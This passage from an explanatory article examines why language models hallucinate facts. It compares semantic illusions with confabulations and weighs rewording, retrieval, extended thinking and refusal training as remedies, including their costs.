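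Facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, would better test whether thinking helps recall, because a model can't infer a person's birthday from other facts about them. Calderon and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Gekhman and colleagues that attributes the benefit of thinking to the extra computation that additional tokens allow and to related facts in the text that prime the answer.

### Supplying outside knowledge

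Kim and colleagues compared how well existing methods correct semantic illusions, which are errors that some rewording can fix, and confabulations, which no rewording can fix. The seven methods based on uncertainty corrected about 30 percent of the semantic illusions they flagged, but only 4 percent of the confabulations. When the labelling prompts allowed "I don't know", the rate for confabulations fell to 2 percent.

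These rates exclude errors that the methods failed to flag. The methods missed about 36 percent of semantic illusions, so they corrected roughly 19 percent of the total. For a typical semantic-illusion question, 13 to 17 percent of paraphrases produced a correct answer. Some of these elaborate methods may therefore be little better than rephrasing the question once.

Confabulations should respond better to methods that add outside knowledge, such as retrieval, which looks up documents and puts them in the prompt. These methods corrected about 20 percent of confabulations, far more than any other group of methods did. But they corrected a larger share of semantic illusions, even though the model could already produce the correct answers to those without help.

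Kim and colleagues suggest that the added text often lacks the fact the model needs. Facts that a model never learned are probably obscure, which also makes them harder to find in documents. Even when a document contains the answer, a semantic illusion is easier to correct, because the text supports an answer that the model already links to the question. With a confabulation, the text may have to overcome a false answer that the model gives however the question is worded.

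Faulty questions probably make the gap look larger than it is. If the reference answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly will be marked wrong however the question is worded, and its answer will be counted as a confabulation. Giving the model an accurate document won't change the result, because the document will confirm the model's answer.

Retrieval can correct both known-fact hallucinations and errors of ignorance if the retrieved text is accurate and relevant. When Hu and colleagues put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, Claude almost stopped confusing them. From memory, it had often failed even when it could answer separate questions about the decisive facts. Developers can use the distinction between the two kinds of error to judge when a remedy that takes fewer resources than retrieval might be enough.

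### Is the comparison circular?

Confabulations are defined as errors that no rewording corrects, so one could object that prompt-based methods are bound to fail on them. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods saw only the original question, never the paraphrases or the labels. The gap also appeared with methods that don't use paraphrases, such as those that alter decoding or read the model's hidden states.

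The reply shows that the methods didn't exploit the labels, but the selection effect remains. The labelling procedure sorts questions by whether a model ever answers them correctly across many attempts, so almost any later attempt will go better on the questions with at least one success. A method that alters decoding also resembles the decoding settings used for labelling.

The labels can still help in choosing a remedy, since they predict which errors a new method is likely to correct, but they aren't independent proof that the model lacks the facts behind its confabulations. NoVo, one of the methods, corrected a few confabulations by using the model's internal states to rank candidate answers. It may have reached stored facts that no prompt elicited, or it may have got the right answer from the candidate list.

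### What to say when the fact won't come

A model should admit when it can't produce a fact, but training can teach this more easily for some errors than for others. Cheang and colleagues trained models to refuse questions that had led to hallucinations while still answering those they had got right. The refusal rate reached 82 percent for unassociated errors, which depend little on the subject's name, but only 33 percent for associated errors, which depend on it strongly. The team attributes the difference to the overlap between the hidden states of associated errors and those of correct answers, which makes the two hard to separate through training.

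Refusal training could therefore remove many wild guesses but leave most of the more plausible errors. In the same study, about 14 of every 100 answers that Llama gave about the most famous subjects were associated errors and 34 were unassociated errors. The team measured the two refusal rates in separate training runs. If one model achieved both, about nine associated errors and six unassociated ones would remain, raising the associated share of errors from 29 to about 60 percent. A developer would also need to know how many correct answers the trained model refused.

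When a model has stored the correct fact, even a successful refusal is a poor result. "I don't know" is better than the wrong answer, "Arctic fox", but the user still doesn't learn that the answer is the polar bear. A tentative answer, such as "possibly the Arctic fox, but I'm not sure", at least prompts the user to check. Kim and colleagues count both refusals and tentative answers as expressions of uncertainty, so their figures don't show how often models give each.

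Their figures also don't show whether models express such doubt about facts they have stored. The share of semantic illusions barely changed when the prompts allowed "I don't know", but this doesn't establish that the models remained confident, because a question that draws nine replies of "I don't know" and one of "polar bear" still counts as a semantic illusion under the labelling rule. Measuring doubt about known facts would require counting the uncertain replies to the questions labelled semantic illusions.

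Ideally, a model that is unsure would do more work before it replies. Calderon and colleagues, citing 2026 research by Yona and colleagues, describe the decision to think as a metacognitive problem, because the model must recognise that direct recall isn't enough. The same signal could prompt a search if thinking didn't help, and an "I don't know" only if the search failed too.

A rule that triggers more thinking or a search only when a model shows signs of doubt would prevent only some hallucinations about facts the model knows. It would never trigger when the model is certain of its wrong answer.

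### The cost of a diagnosis

Kim and colleagues recommend rewording a question before adding outside knowledge, since that may make retrieval unnecessary. This is good advice for researchers, who can check the responses against an answer key, but users don't have one. Most paraphrases of a typical semantic-illusion question draw wrong answers, so a majority vote would usually select a wrong answer. Disagreement among the responses would still give the user a useful reason to look the answer up.

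Rewording can also cost more than the search it is supposed to avoid. Suppose that ten paraphrases cost as much as ten ordinary queries, that a search costs $s$ queries, and that rewording settles a share $q$ of the questions. Trying it first saves money only if

$$10 < q\,s$$

Semantic illusions made up 62 percent of the failures in the study by Kim and colleagues. Even if rewording settled all of them, paraphrasing would be worthwhile only if a search took more effort than 16 queries. In practice $q$, the share of failures that rewording settles, would be much lower, because the user must also recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. Thinking needs only one reply, though a longer one, and can recover about half of the encoded facts that a strong model fails to recall directly.

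A developer could instead diagnose a model's errors in advance and choose a remedy for each type of question. Calderon and colleagues put the cost of fully testing a leading model on their benchmark at about $500, or 23 cents per fact, and say that using fewer samples or dropping the multiple-choice questions would make it much cheaper. Depending on the results, the developer might use thinking for reverse questions and for obscure subjects that the model has probably encoded, and send questions about recent events or local businesses straight to a search engine. Developers would have to repeat the test for each new model and for each subject area that Wikipedia covers poorly.
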